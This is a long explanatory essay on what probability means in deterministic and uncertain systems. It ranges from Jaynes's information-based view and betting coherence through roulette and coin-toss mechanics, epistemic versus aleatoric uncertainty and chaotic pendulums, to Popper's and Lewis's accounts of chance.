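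Jaynes also argued that probabilities depend on our information and need not follow causes. Suppose a detector that clicks at a steady average rate has clicked ten times in two minutes. Each click was equally likely to come in either minute, so the probability that five came in each is 252/1,024, or about 25%. The later clicks can't have influenced the earlier ones, but knowing the total changes what we should believe about the earlier ones. The average rate governs how often the detector clicks, but once we know the total, it doesn't affect this probability.

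This shows that some probabilities express only inference, but not that all of them do. Someone who believes in chances could say that each click had a real chance of occurring, and that the 25% is what a sensible person infers from those chances.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised Jaynes's view in *Probability is in the Mind* (2008). His main example is a coin that you know to be biased, without knowing which way or by how much. Someone who thinks the coin has its own probability of landing heads must say that this probability could be anything except one half. But if you have to bet on the next toss, one half is the sensible number to use, because your information favours neither side. Yudkowsky then imagines a machine that tosses a coin and produces heads half the time. A sharp-eyed robot watching it might predict each toss with 90% accuracy. Yudkowsky argues that neither figure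 is the real probability, because there isn't one, and that the figures differ because the robot and an ordinary onlooker have different information.

### Why ignorance should follow the rules of probability

The usual argument that a person's uncertainty should obey the mathematics of probability uses bets. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% probability that the outer rod will be on the left in five seconds, and a 60% probability that it will be on the right. If she means it, she should think 60p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the rod is on the left, and the same for a ticket on the right. An opponent sells her both for £1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she loses 20p wherever the rod ends up.

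She also loses if she lowers both numbers to 40%, because the opponent then buys both tickets from her for 80p and she has to pay out £1. She is safe only if her two prices add up to exactly £1, which is the rule that the probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive outcomes add up to 1. Similar bets lead to the other basic rules. Primas describes subjective probability as the betting rate that a person considers fair, and explains that such rates are coherent if no series of bets can make the person certain to lose.

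The argument assumes that the forecaster will buy or sell at the same price. A more cautious person might pay at most 50p for either ticket and sell one for no less than 70p, and no opponent could exploit her. So the argument shows that anyone who uses exact probabilities to guide decisions should make those probabilities obey the rules, but not that everyone must have an exact probability for everything.

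Coherence also leaves a lot of freedom. A forecaster who gives 99% to the left and 1% to the right is perfectly coherent, even if she has never looked at the pendulum. What disciplines her is evidence, which enters through Bayes' rule, just as a camera reading updates a pendulum's density. For a single hypothesis, the rule is

P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence).

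Suppose the biased coin lands on one side 80% of the time, and we think that side is equally likely to be heads or tails. The probability of heads on the first toss is ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.5. If the coin lands heads, then by Bayes' rule the probability that it favours heads rises from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.8. The probability of heads on the second toss is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

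If you had known that the coin was fair, you would still say 50% after one head. Knowing that a coin is fair and knowing nothing about it both give 50% for the first toss, so people sometimes complain that a single number can't distinguish the two. The difference appears in how the probability changes with evidence.

### Predicting roulette

Roulette is a real example of information changing a probability. Casinos usually accept bets for a while after the ball starts moving, which leaves time to measure its motion. In *Predicting the outcome of roulette* (2012), Michael Small and Chi Kong Tse tried this on a casino-grade wheel with 37 pockets, on which a bettor without measurements loses an average of 2.7% of each stake.

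Their model is simple. The ball circles the outer rim until it is too slow to stay there, which happens at the angular velocity

ω_c = √[(g/r) tan α],

where r is the radius of the rim and α the slope of the track. If the ball starts at ω₀ and slows down at a steady rate a, it leaves the rim after a time (ω₀ − ω_c)/a. Throwing the ball harder delays this moment without making it harder to predict. The ball then spirals inwards until it hits one of several metal deflectors, and by calculating how far the wheel has turned by then, a bettor can estimate which pockets will be underneath.

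Small and Tse first timed the ball and wheel by hand, pressing a button as each passed a fixed point. They predicted the correct half of the wheel in 13 of 22 spins, or 59%, compared with about 49% expected from guessing. A bettor with that success rate would gain an average of 18% per bet. But 22 spins is a small sample. Small and Tse put the probability of such a result by luck at under 15%, while a direct calculation for 13 or more correct guesses gives about 22%. They also named the exact pocket three times, which is stronger evidence because it would happen by luck only about 2% of the time.

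They then mounted a camera above the wheel, recorded 700 spins and compared the predicted pocket with the actual one. For 30 of the 37 possible distances between the two, the number of spins was within the range that chance would produce 90% of the time. Chance alone would put about 33 of the distances within that range, so most of the results looked nearly random even with the camera's measurements. But the ball landed in the predicted pocket more often than it would in the range that chance produces 99% of the time. The measurements evidently carried some information about the outcome, and the ball's bounces destroyed most of it.

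A roulette wheel that isn't quite level is easier to beat because the ball tends to leave the rim from one side. Small and Tse report that the mathematician Edward Thorp found such wheels at about a third of the Las Vegas casino tables he studied, and that he claimed an expected gain of 15% on them, or 44% with a pocket-sized computer.

The croupier and the bettor with a stopwatch should give different probabilities for where the same ball will land, as we would expect from Laplace's urns. This doesn't settle what probability is, because each number could also be a frequency. About 49% of all spins end in a given set of 18 pockets, and perhaps 59% do among spins where the bettor's timings point to that set. Someone who takes probabilities to be frequencies can accept both numbers, because they describe different groups of spins.

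### Ignorance of a computation

Laplace's demon had to know the state of everything and work out the consequences. We can know a system's state and still be unable to work out what follows from it. For example, a programmer may know the four numbers that fully specify the starting state of a simulated double pendulum, but until the program has run, nobody knows where the outer rod will be after a simulated minute. If the programmer had to bet on whether it would be on the left or the right, it would be reasonable to treat the two as about equally likely.

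No one has calculated the 10³⁰th decimal digit of pi. Its value follows from the definition of pi and involves no physical process, so it is not a matter of chance. Still, it seems sensible to say that the probability of it being a 7 is 10%. This supports the view that probability measures ignorance, because it is hard to see what else that 10% could measure.

It also exposes a gap in the mathematics. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1 and every contradiction a probability of 0. The statement that this digit is a 7 is one or the other, so its probability cannot be 10%. The betting argument also rules out 10%, because an opponent who had calculated the digit could sell you a ticket on a wrong digit, which would lose in every logically possible case. In effect, the theory assumes a reasoner who already knows all the logical consequences of their beliefs.

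Nobody knows every logical connection among their beliefs, so the coherence argument can't apply to real people as it stands. One repair requires a person's probabilities to be consistent only with the logical connections they have had time to work out. Another requires only that no opponent with limited computing power can win unlimited amounts by betting against them. Both approaches are more complicated than the standard theory.

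A probability density over starting states, together with the equations of motion, determines the exact probability of each outcome. Forecasters only estimate that probability, using an ensemble of simulations run from a sample of starting states. They therefore accept some uncertainty about the result of a computation, in the form of sampling error.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Engineers and machine-learning researchers often divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more information could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin word for a dice game, is the part they attribute to randomness and regard as irreducible.

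Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. You may be as unsure of this as of a coin toss, but a dictionary would settle it. They say that no extra information would help with the coin, "except Laplace's demon". For anyone who thinks coin tosses are deterministic, that exception means that uncertainty about the coin is also a lack of knowledge. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a report from the US National Academies, makes no such exception and describes the results of coin tosses and dice rolls as inherently random and "not reducible by further study". Small and Tse reduced the uncertainty about a roulette wheel with a stopwatch and some mechanics, so this is hard to accept as a general claim about gambling devices.

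The engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen proposed a more careful definition in *Aleatory or epistemic?* (2009). An uncertainty is epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it, with more data or a better model, and aleatory if they don't. The classification therefore depends on the model. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) explain in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* that a die roll is aleatory in a model that records only which face lands upwards, but that a richer model could track the die's motion and predict the result. They add that in standard quantum mechanics, no richer model would remove the uncertainty about radioactive decay. The word "aleatory" therefore covers both uncertainty that a richer model could remove and uncertainty that no model could.

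Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen still think the distinction is useful, partly because epistemic uncertainty can link events that look independent. Suppose two bolts come from the same batch. The batch is either good, with a 1% probability that any given bolt fails, or bad, with a 9% probability, and both are equally plausible. Each bolt then has a 5% probability of failing. An engineer who attributed that 5% to pure randomness in each bolt would treat the failures as independent and calculate the probability of both bolts failing as 0.05², or 0.25%. The correct figure is the average of 0.01² and 0.09², which is 0.41%, so she would overestimate the structure's safety.

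Researchers still disagree about how to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Bickford-Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that two categories are too few for all the quantities that machine-learning researchers care about. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty fits neither category, because no amount of ordinary training data reduces it but one observation of a different kind removes it completely. Similarly, tossing other coins won't help you learn which side of a coin under a cup is facing up, but lifting the cup will. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) sensibly concludes that people should call uncertainty reducible only relative to a stated resource, such as more data or a new measurement.

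Some people go further and reject the aleatoric label for classical systems, except as a practical convenience. They argue that if coins, dice and turbulent air follow deterministic laws, Laplace's demon would have no uncertainty about any of them. In their view, an engineer who calls the remaining noise irreducible is mistaking a choice about where to stop modelling for a fact about nature. Only quantum events could then be truly aleatoric, and even those would not be under deterministic interpretations of quantum mechanics.

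If the laws of nature are deterministic, this view is right about the world, but it can suggest that better prediction only takes more effort. For a pendulum whose errors grow exponentially at an average rate of 3 per second, a one-minute forecast would require starting angles accurate to about 10⁻⁷⁸ radian. No instrument could achieve that, because quantum mechanics sets a far coarser limit. An engineer deciding what to measure is therefore right to treat the pendulum's position after a minute as irreducibly uncertain, even if Laplace's demon could predict it.

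### Ignorance does not pick out one set of numbers

If probabilities come from ignorance, someone who knows almost nothing needs a way to choose them. Laplace proposed dividing the possibilities into equally possible cases, meaning cases "we may be equally undecided about", and counting how many are favourable. Philosophers now call this the principle of indifference. The method is ambiguous because there may be several ways to divide the same possibilities.

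Laplace knew of one such problem, which concerns the probability of getting at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin. The mathematician Jean d'Alembert counted three cases: heads on the first toss, which ends the game, tails then heads, and tails twice. Two of the three include a head, so he got ⅔. Laplace counted all four combinations of two tosses and got ¾. Laplace was right, because heads on the first toss is twice as probable as either of the other cases. But we already need probabilities for the individual tosses to know that.

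With continuous quantities, we may have no way to tell which division into equally likely cases is right. Suppose all you know about a spinning rod is that its speed is between zero and a maximum. Let x be its speed as a fraction of the maximum. If you treat equal ranges of speed as equally likely, the probability that x is less than ½ is 50%. But you know just as little about the rod's kinetic energy, which is proportional to x². A rod at half speed has a quarter of the maximum energy, so if you treat equal ranges of energy as equally likely instead, the probability that x is less than ½ is 25%.

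Defenders of the view disagree about how to reply. Followers of the statisticians Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage don't rely on the principle. For them, a starting probability is a personal judgement that only has to be coherent, so two people with identical information may differ. Jaynes, as Yudkowsky describes him in *Probability is Subjectively Objective* (2008), believed that each state of information has only one correct starting distribution. On that approach, the puzzle about the rod leaves out something that matters, such as how the rod came to be spinning. This is often a fair reply, but it makes the probability depend partly on facts about the rod and not only on our ignorance.

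In a chaotic system, the choice may stop mattering. Take x as the starting number for the doubling map. Indifference about x gives the map's invariant density, ρ = 1. Indifference about x² gives the density 2x, and after n steps the map turns this into

ρ(x, n) = 1 + (2x − 1)/2ⁿ.

The probability that the number is less than ½ is then ½ − ¼ × (½)ⁿ. It starts at 25%, reaches 37.5% after one step and 49.98% after ten. Two people who disagreed widely about the starting number would make almost identical forecasts, even though neither had learned anything.

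This doesn't justify the principle in every case. Short forecasts still depend on the starting density, and two people who start with different probabilities for a frictionless pendulum's energy will disagree about it forever unless someone measures it.

### Ignorance does not explain stable frequencies

The other main objection is that ignorance does not seem to explain why repeated experiments produce stable frequencies. The philosopher Louis Vervoort, in *A unified interpretation of probability* (2026), defends a version of the theory that probabilities are long-run frequencies. He points out that scientists always test probabilities by counting how often things happen, and that these frequencies settle down in long series of trials under similar conditions. He considers this one of the best-supported facts in science, and one that needs explaining. A casino's income from roulette is steady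 because the ball lands about equally often in each pocket, and it would do so even if nobody had an opinion about it.

Your ignorance of which way the biased coin leans justifies a probability of one half for heads on the first toss. But in a thousand tosses the coin will come up heads about 800 times or about 200 times, and your state of mind does not affect which.

De Finetti had a partial answer, which Primas describes. If you think the order of the tosses is irrelevant, you give the same probability to any two sequences with the same number of heads. De Finetti called such tosses exchangeable. He proved that if you think this about a series of any length, your probabilities are exactly those of someone who believes the coin has a fixed but unknown long-run frequency and updates their beliefs about it as the results come in. You can therefore expect frequencies to settle down, and learn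 from them, without believing that the coin has a chance of its own.

The theorem also explains why people come to agree. Suppose you think the coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, while a friend thinks there is only a 1% chance that it favours heads. Your probability of heads on the next toss is then 50%, and your friend's is about 21%. If the next ten tosses include eight heads, Bayes' rule raises your probability to 80% and your friend's to 79%.

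This account covers what people should expect, but it doesn't explain why actual tosses match those expectations. Exchangeability is a judgement about the tosses, and it could easily have been a bad one, for instance if coins landed heads all morning and tails all afternoon. They don't, and the reason must have something to do with how people throw coins and how a coin's motion turns small differences in the throw into different results. Jaynes's followers can accept such an explanation and say that a forecaster who gives heads a probability of one half is using knowledge of it. But then that probability depends as much on the physics of the coin as on the forecaster's ignorance.

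## The view that the dynamics fix the probabilities

A coin lands heads about half the time for almost everyone who tosses it, although no two people throw exactly alike. In many other deterministic systems too, nearly every reasonable density of starting states leads to the same probabilities for the outcomes, because the motion removes the differences between densities. Some physicists and philosophers conclude that the dynamics fix these probabilities, so that someone who gave heads a probability of 90% would be factually wrong about coins.

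Primas gives the example of Galton's board, on which balls fall through rows of pins. A tiny difference in where a ball hits a pin decides whether it goes left or right, so nobody can predict where a single ball will end up. Yet a few hundred balls always pile up in much the same bell shape. Primas considers the instability that produces this pattern an objective feature of the system.

### Red and black on a spinning wheel

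A wheel with alternating red and black sectors illustrates the argument. Someone spins the wheel, friction stops it, and the colour under a fixed pointer wins. A wheel that starts at angular velocity ω and slows at a steady rate a turns through an angle of ω²/(2a) before it stops, as the mathematician Keller showed in *The Probability of Heads* (1986). The starting speed therefore determines the colour, and the range of possible starting speeds divides into strips that lead alternately to red and black.

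Suppose the wheel has 36 sectors of 10 degrees each, starts at about 10 radians per second, and slows by 0.5 radians per second every second. It turns about 16 times before stopping after 20 seconds. Starting it 0.0087 radians per second faster, an increase of less than 0.1 percent, carries it one sector further. This increase in speed is the width of a strip, w.

Let f be the probability density of the starting speed, and let V be its total variation, which means the sum of all its rises and falls. Pair each red strip with the black strip just above it, and write rₖ for the speed at which the kth red strip begins. Then

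P(red) − P(black) = ∫ Σ [f(rₖ + y) − f(rₖ + y + w)] dy,

where the sum runs over the pairs and y runs from 0 to w. For each value of y, the sum adds up changes in f over separate stretches of speed, so it can't be larger than V. The integral therefore can't be larger than wV. Since the probabilities of red and black add up to 1, the probability of red differs from one half by only half as much:

|P(red) − ½| ≤ wV/2.

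A bell curve with standard deviation s rises to a height of about 0.4/s and falls back again, so V is about 0.8/s and the limit is about 0.4w/s. If the spinner's speeds have a standard deviation of 0.5 radians per second, the limit is 0.007, and the probability of red lies between 49.3% and 50.7%. A stronger or less consistent spinner would get practically the same result. (The strips actually become slightly narrower as the speed rises, but neighbouring strips differ by less than a tenth of one percent.)

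The probability of red is close to 50% even when the strips are not very narrow compared with the spread of the distribution. For a bell curve whose standard deviation is only one strip width, it is within half a percentage point of 50%.

The argument fails if the density is sharply peaked. If a machine spins the wheel at speeds with a standard deviation of only 0.001 radians per second, the formula gives a limit of about 3.5, which rules out nothing. If the machine also aims at the middle of a red strip, red wins more than 99.99% of the time. The argument can also fail when the density is broad. Someone who could vary the speed widely but always land in a red strip would get red on every spin. Their density would rise and fall at every strip, which would make V enormous.

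### Four versions of the argument

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré used this argument for roulette around 1900. He let the density be almost any smooth function and showed that red and black become equally probable as the sectors become narrower. Mathematicians later called this the method of arbitrary functions. Keller points out that Poincaré's model involved no mechanics. Poincaré assumed a density for how far the wheel turns, without deriving it from the push and the friction.

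In the 1930s the mathematician Eberhard Hopf added mechanics to the argument. This makes it more convincing, because we no longer have to assume that the strips are narrow. On Keller's wheel their width is proportional to 1/ω, so a harder spin produces narrower strips on the same wheel. *Probability, physics, and the coin toss* (Mahadevan and Yong, 2011) credits Hopf with showing how physical processes can produce nearly constant frequencies.

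The philosopher Michael Strevens developed the idea into a general account of probability in deterministic systems. He calls a system microconstant for an outcome if we can divide its starting conditions into small regions so that the same fraction of each region leads to that outcome. He calls this fraction the strike ratio. The strike ratio for red on our wheel is one half, and it would be one third if every third sector were red. As long as the starting density is nearly flat across each region, the outcome's probability is close to the strike ratio, however much the density varies over longer distances.

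Wayne Myrvold, also a philosopher, starts from what people believe. Suppose one gambler expects the croupier to spin the wheel at about 9 radians per second and another expects about 11. After working out the consequences, both give red a probability of one half. When the dynamics lead all reasonable beliefs about the starting state to nearly the same probability, Myrvold calls that shared value an epistemic chance. It is epistemic because it comes from beliefs, but it resembles a chance because people can be wrong about it, for instance by misjudging how many sectors are red.

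### The mechanics of a coin toss

Keller applied the same reasoning to a thin coin that starts heads up, spins exactly end over end, meets no air resistance and lands without bouncing, as it would in mud. A coin thrown upwards at speed u stays in the air for about 2u/g seconds and turns through an angle of 2uω/g. It lands heads if this angle is within a quarter turn of a whole number of turns. The boundaries between heads and tails are therefore the curves

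ω = (2n ± ½) × πg/(2u), for n = 0, 1, 2, and so on.

A coin that rises one foot is in the air for half a second. The statistician Persi Diaconis watched typical tosses under a strobe light and found that the coins turned about 38 times a second, or 19 times per toss. One more turn per second adds half a turn to the flight and reverses the result. Each of the coin's strips therefore spans nearly 3% of the usual spin rate, much more than our wheel's strips do. If someone always threw a coin to the same height and its spin rate varied with a standard deviation of half a turn per second, they could get heads up to about 68% of the time.

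Keller proved that as a coin's upward speed and spin increase, the probability of heads approaches one half for any continuous starting density. He notes that symmetry between the two faces can't explain this result, since the coin in his model always starts heads up.

Tossing a coin is sensitive to the starting conditions, but it isn't chaotic. During the flight, an error in the spin rate produces an error in the angle that grows in proportion to time. At 38 turns per second, a 1% error in the spin rate puts the angle off by about a fifth of a turn after half a second. Because this growth is linear rather than exponential, the Lyapunov exponent for the flight is zero. Bounces on a hard floor can magnify errors much faster. But chaos requires errors to keep growing on average in the long run, and the coin soon comes to rest.

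The argument therefore requires strips that are narrow compared with the uncertainty about the start. Chaos produces them quickly, but they can arise without it. Suppose a double pendulum's errors grow at an average rate of 3 per second. After t seconds, the ranges of starting angle that put its outer rod on the left or the right are very roughly exp(−3t) radian wide. After two seconds they are about 0.0025 radian wide, and an instrument accurate to 0.0001 radian can still distinguish them. After five seconds they are about 0.0000003 radian wide, and the instrument's readings no longer make either side more likely.

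Mahadevan and Yong show why the mechanics matter by asking how thick a coin must be to land on its edge a third of the time. The mathematician John von Neumann is said to have answered 0.354 of the diameter. Mahadevan and Yong think he assumed that every orientation in space is equally likely. But a coin spinning end over end can reach only some orientations, and its thickness must be 0.577 of the diameter. Their experiments with vigorously spun thick coins agreed with this second figure. Someone who didn't know how the coin moved would have no good reason to prefer either figure.

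### The bias towards the starting side

Real coins wobble as well as turn over. Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery worked out in 2007 what this does to a coin that someone catches in the hand. Imagine an arrow sticking straight up out of the coin's upper face before the toss. During the flight, the arrow moves around a fixed axis, the direction of the coin's angular momentum, and always makes the same angle ψ with it. Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026) explains their formula for how far the arrow points upwards:

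τ = cos²ψ + sin²ψ cos θ.

Here θ is how far round the axis the arrow has moved. The starting side is up whenever τ is positive. In a perfect end-over-end toss, ψ is 90 degrees, the first term vanishes and τ is positive exactly half the time. At any other angle, the first term is positive and the starting side spends more than half the time on top. If the toss is vigorous enough to make every value of θ equally likely at the catch, the probability of landing on the starting side is

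p = ½ + (1/π) × arcsin(cot²ψ)

for ψ between 45 and 135 degrees. This gives 50.2% at 85 degrees, 51.0% at 80 and 60.8% at 60. Below 45 degrees the coin never turns over at all, although it may look as if it does.

High-speed films of 27 tosses suggested an average of about 51%. Diaconis told Science News that "you can't toss a coin fairly", however vigorously you throw it. Throwing harder spreads θ more evenly but doesn't change ψ.

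Testing such a small bias takes many tosses. Su's *Are Coins Fair?* puts the number needed to tell 51% from 50% at about 250,000, though 40,000 would be enough to separate the two by four standard errors. Janet Larwood and Priscilla Ku made 40,000 tosses, but their results were ambiguous. Larwood's coins landed on the starting side 51.2% of the time, and Ku's 50.1%.

*Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) reports 350,757 tosses by 48 people using 44 kinds of coin. Some tossers were students working on their theses, and others joined coin-tossing "marathons" of up to 12 hours. They tossed in series of about 100, choosing the first starting side at random and starting each later toss from the side on which the coin had just landed. They caught the coin in the hand, repeated the toss if they dropped it, and filmed themselves.

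The coins landed on the starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8%. That is about 2,700 more than half, a difference of nine standard deviations. An analysis that allowed for differences between people favoured a same-side bias over no bias by about 2,359 to 1. The coins came up heads 50.0% of the time, as the theory predicts when the starting side is random. A gambler who knew the starting side would gain about $19 from a thousand one-dollar bets.

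The tossers knew what the experiment was testing, and Bartoš and colleagues couldn't completely rule out that some tossers influenced the results, though they found nothing suspicious in the videos. In a smaller replication, 820 people made ten tosses each and got 50.9%. This agrees with the main result but is weak evidence on its own, since chance could easily produce a difference that small.

The experiment supports the mechanical account well, because the prediction came first and nobody would have guessed it from the coin's symmetry. But it also shows a limit, because individual tossers' coins landed on the starting side between 48.7% and 60.1% of the time, more variation than luck would explain. The bias also fell with practice, from an estimated 51.5% at the start to almost nothing after about 10,000 tosses, possibly because people learned to toss with less wobble. The coin's motion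 cancels out small differences in timing but not differences in wobble, so the probability of landing on the starting side depends on who is tossing. The probability of heads from a random starting side is still one half for everyone.

### Predicting how often a double pendulum flips

Haham and Kol used phase-space volumes to predict how often the outer rod of a frictionless double pendulum goes over the top. They compare an ensemble of pendulums with the same energy to a gas that fills a container. A flip corresponds to crossing a membrane inside it. The average flip rate is then

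flip rate = flux through the membrane / total volume,

where the flux is the volume of states that crosses the membrane, in either direction, per unit of time. We can calculate both quantities from the energy formula without following any pendulum's motion.

For an upright release, we can almost calculate the average flip rate by hand. A flip here means that the outer rod passes the upward vertical. With masses, lengths and gravity all set to 1, the formulas of Haham and Kol give a flux of 64 and a volume of about 302. Dividing the flux by the volume gives 0.21 flips per unit of time. For rods 1 metre long, that unit is 0.32 seconds, so the outer rod should pass the top about once every 1.5 seconds on average.

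This count includes cases in which the rod barely crosses the vertical and slips straight back. Haham and Kol prefer a boundary based on a repeating motion in which the outer rod stays balanced near the top while the inner rod swings below it. Their boundary excludes these quick returns, which raise the simpler count by about 13%.

The prediction and the simulated averages agree to within 1%, which is a good check on the calculation but not evidence that chaos fixes the probabilities. The ensemble started with the invariant density, which the motion leaves unchanged, so its average rate had to match the prediction whether the individual motions were chaotic or regular.

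Single paths provide a better test. Haham and Kol followed 100 pendulums at each energy for the equivalent of nearly nine hours with 1-metre rods, and removed the regular ones. The flip rate of a single chaotic pendulum typically differed from the prediction by about 1% at intermediate energies and 2.7% over the full range they studied. In separate runs, following the pendulums four times as long roughly halved the differences between their flip rates, much as a longer series of coin tosses brings the share of heads closer to one half. The long-run flip rate of a chaotic pendulum therefore seems to depend on its energy but not otherwise on how it started.

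Regular islands cause disagreement with the prediction because it averages over all states of a given energy, while a single pendulum can't move between an island and the chaotic region. The inner rods of pendulums in the islands never flip, and their outer rods flip unusually often. Leaving these pendulums out therefore lowers the average rate for outer rods to slightly below the prediction. The differences are largest at the lowest energies, where flips are rare, and grow again at the highest, where the islands appear.

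In the islands, the starting density always affects the probabilities. Two forecasters who disagree about whether a pendulum began in an island will disagree about its flip rate for as long as it swings.

### The objection that the argument is circular

Each of these arguments assumes a density of starting states and derives from it a probability for an outcome. Keller acknowledges that the coin's outcome is random "because we have assumed that the initial conditions are random". Critics object that this is circular as an account of where probability comes from, because it explains the probability of red by assuming probabilities for the starting speed, which also need an explanation.

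Part of the answer is that the argument derives a definite probability for red from a weak assumption, that the density is smooth on the scale of the strips. Smoothness is also less arbitrary than indifference. Treating all speeds as equally likely conflicts with treating all energies as equally likely, but for a fast-spinning wheel, a density that varies gently with speed also varies gently with energy. The probability of red is therefore close to one half whichever variable is used.

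Still, the wheel's equations don't rule out the density that covers only the red strips, so we need some other reason to ignore it.

Strevens finds the reason in the speeds of actual spins. If we plotted the speeds of a long series of spins, the plot would be roughly smooth across neighbouring strips. We can state this fact about how people spin wheels without mentioning probability, which avoids the most obvious circularity. Strevens adds that the smoothness must be robust, so that the speeds would still have been smoothly spread if the spins had gone slightly differently. But some of these alternatives would give an uneven spread, so he can require only that most of them give a smooth one. Defining "most" for infinitely many possibilities requires some way to measure them, and critics can ask why that measure isn't another probability.

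Myrvold accepts that his account starts with something like probability, but says it is only a degree of belief. Nobody could reasonably be confident that a spin's speed lies in one of the red strips without knowing whether it is 9 or 11 radians per second, because human knowledge doesn't come in that form. Myrvold can therefore exclude such beliefs without assuming any chances. But his chances then depend on people's knowledge being limited. Laplace's demon would know the exact speed, so it would give red a probability of either 0 or 1.

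The doubling map reaches the same even density however narrow the starting interval, and so however small the initial uncertainty. Caprara and Vulpiani conclude from this that the final density is an objective property of the map. They admit that the argument fails if the width is exactly zero, and that someone might therefore call the probabilities epistemic, but they "do not insist further" on the point.

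A starting interval of zero width is a special case because the result depends on which limit we take first. If we fix the number of steps and shrink the interval to a point, the probability that the number ends up below one half becomes either 0 or 1. If we fix the interval and increase the number of steps, the probability approaches one half. Someone whose measurements always leave some uncertainty is in the second situation, though that is a fact about the person as well as the map.

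Caprara and Vulpiani also point to frequencies along a single path. They call a system ergodic if the share of time it spends in each region equals that region's probability under the invariant density. This share is an objective property of the path, and we can measure it without choosing a starting density. But some paths are exceptions, such as the doubling map's path that alternates forever between 1/3 and 2/3. The starting numbers of these paths have a total length of zero, but that is a reason to ignore them only if we already take length as a guide to what to expect.

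In a letter to Popper, Einstein rejected Popper's claim that statistical conclusions can never follow from a deterministic theory, and gave the theory of gases as a counterexample. Physicists do derive such conclusions, but they also make an assumption about which starting states are typical. Best-system theories, which define chances as the probabilities in the best overall summary of the world's history, offer another way to justify that assumption.

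The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that equations of motion alone produce probabilities. It is much weaker against the claim that the wheel's probability of red is more than opinion. Two people can agree that this probability is one half while disagreeing about how fast the wheel will spin and about what probability is, and either of them would lose money on average by betting on red at odds that imply a 90% chance.

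### Counting nearby starting states

One proposal is meant to define an objective probability for a single event, such as an election result, even if the world is deterministic. It starts with all the states of the world that differ from the exact present state by less than some small amount, ε. The probability of the event is the share of those states that lead to it.

This share depends on ε. If ε is extremely small, all the nearby states lead to the same result and the share is 0 or 1. If ε is very large, the "nearby" states no longer resemble the actual world. The proposal assumes that the share stays nearly constant over a wide range in between, and takes that value as the probability.

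This works well for the wheel. Suppose its actual starting speed lies in a red strip. If ε is smaller than the distance to the edge of the strip, the share for red is 1. Once ε exceeds 0.2 radians per second, the share stays within about two percentage points of one half. The calculation doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, and it requires only a single spin.

Before a double pendulum's motion has had time to mix nearby states, however, the choice of ε determines what share of them lead to a given outcome. Suppose we release the pendulum at rest with the inner rod leaning 0.01 radian to the right and the outer rod leaning so that the pendulum folds at its middle joint. The inner rod will first fall to the right. If we vary only the size and direction of this lean, the share of nearby states in which the inner rod first falls to the right is 100% for any ε below 0.01 radian, 75% at 0.02 and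 60% at 0.05. As ε grows, the share keeps falling towards one half without settling at any value in between.

The proposal also needs a way to measure the distance between two states and the size of a set of states in phase space. Volume in phase space is a natural choice for a pendulum, because the motion preserves it. But nobody has given a measure that everyone should accept for a whole world that includes an election, and different measures could give different shares. Defining probability as a share of nearby states therefore does not answer the circularity objection, because we still have to say why equal volumes should count equally.

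## The view that only undetermined events are random

On this view, the words "chance" and "random" apply only to events that the past and the laws of nature do not determine. The decay of a radioactive atom may be random in this sense, but the motion of a deterministic double pendulum is not. A person who holds this view can accept every calculation about coins, wheels and pendulums and still deny that any of the resulting probabilities is a chance.

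An advantage of calling only undetermined events random is that two people with different instruments can still agree on whether a pendulum is random. A forecaster who was told that an outcome is random would also learn that no measurement of the present could reveal it.

Karl Popper and the American philosopher David Lewis held this view. Popper wrote in 1982 that objective physical probabilities are "incompatible with determinism", and Lewis wrote in 1986 that reconciling chance with determinism "can't be done". Glynn (2010) quotes them both in *Deterministic Chance* and complains that people have often assumed the view without arguing for it.

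### Why the next flip has a chance of one or zero

The basic argument starts with a frictionless double pendulum in mid-swing and the question of whether its outer rod will go over the top in the next five seconds.

1. The pendulum's exact state and the laws of motion allow only one future.
2. In that future, the rod either goes over the top within five seconds or doesn't.
3. A chance doesn't depend on what anyone knows, so it must take account of the pendulum's whole state, including the decimal places that nobody can measure.
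4. Given the whole state, the probability of a flip is one or zero.
5. A forecaster who gives 62% must be leaving out part of the state, so the 62% reflects missing information.

Critics mostly attack the claim that a chance must take account of the whole state.

The conclusion sounds odd when applied to gambling. *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* explains that, on this view, a deterministic coin's chance of landing heads is 1 if it is going to land heads and 0 otherwise. Nobody could know the chance before the toss without knowing the result. The 50% that gamblers rely on would still be useful, but it wouldn't be the coin's chance of landing heads.

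### The Principal Principle

Lewis (1980), in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, worked out how knowing a chance should affect belief. In his example, someone will toss a coin at noon, and you are sure that its chance of landing heads is 50%. You should then believe to degree 50% that it will land heads. Learning that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses should not change your degree of belief if you remain sure of the chance, because the earlier tosses matter only as evidence about the chance. But if a reliable witness tells you in the afternoon that the coin fell heads, you should be nearly certain of it, even though the chance just before noon was 50%.

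Lewis called the general rule the Principal Principle:

C(A | XE) = x.

Here A is an outcome, such as heads, and X is the statement that the chance of A at time t is x. E is any other evidence compatible with X and admissible at t. C stands for the degrees of belief of a reasonable person who starts with no evidence, and the vertical bar means "given". In words, if you know that the chance of an outcome is x and have no inadmissible evidence, you should believe in that outcome to degree x.

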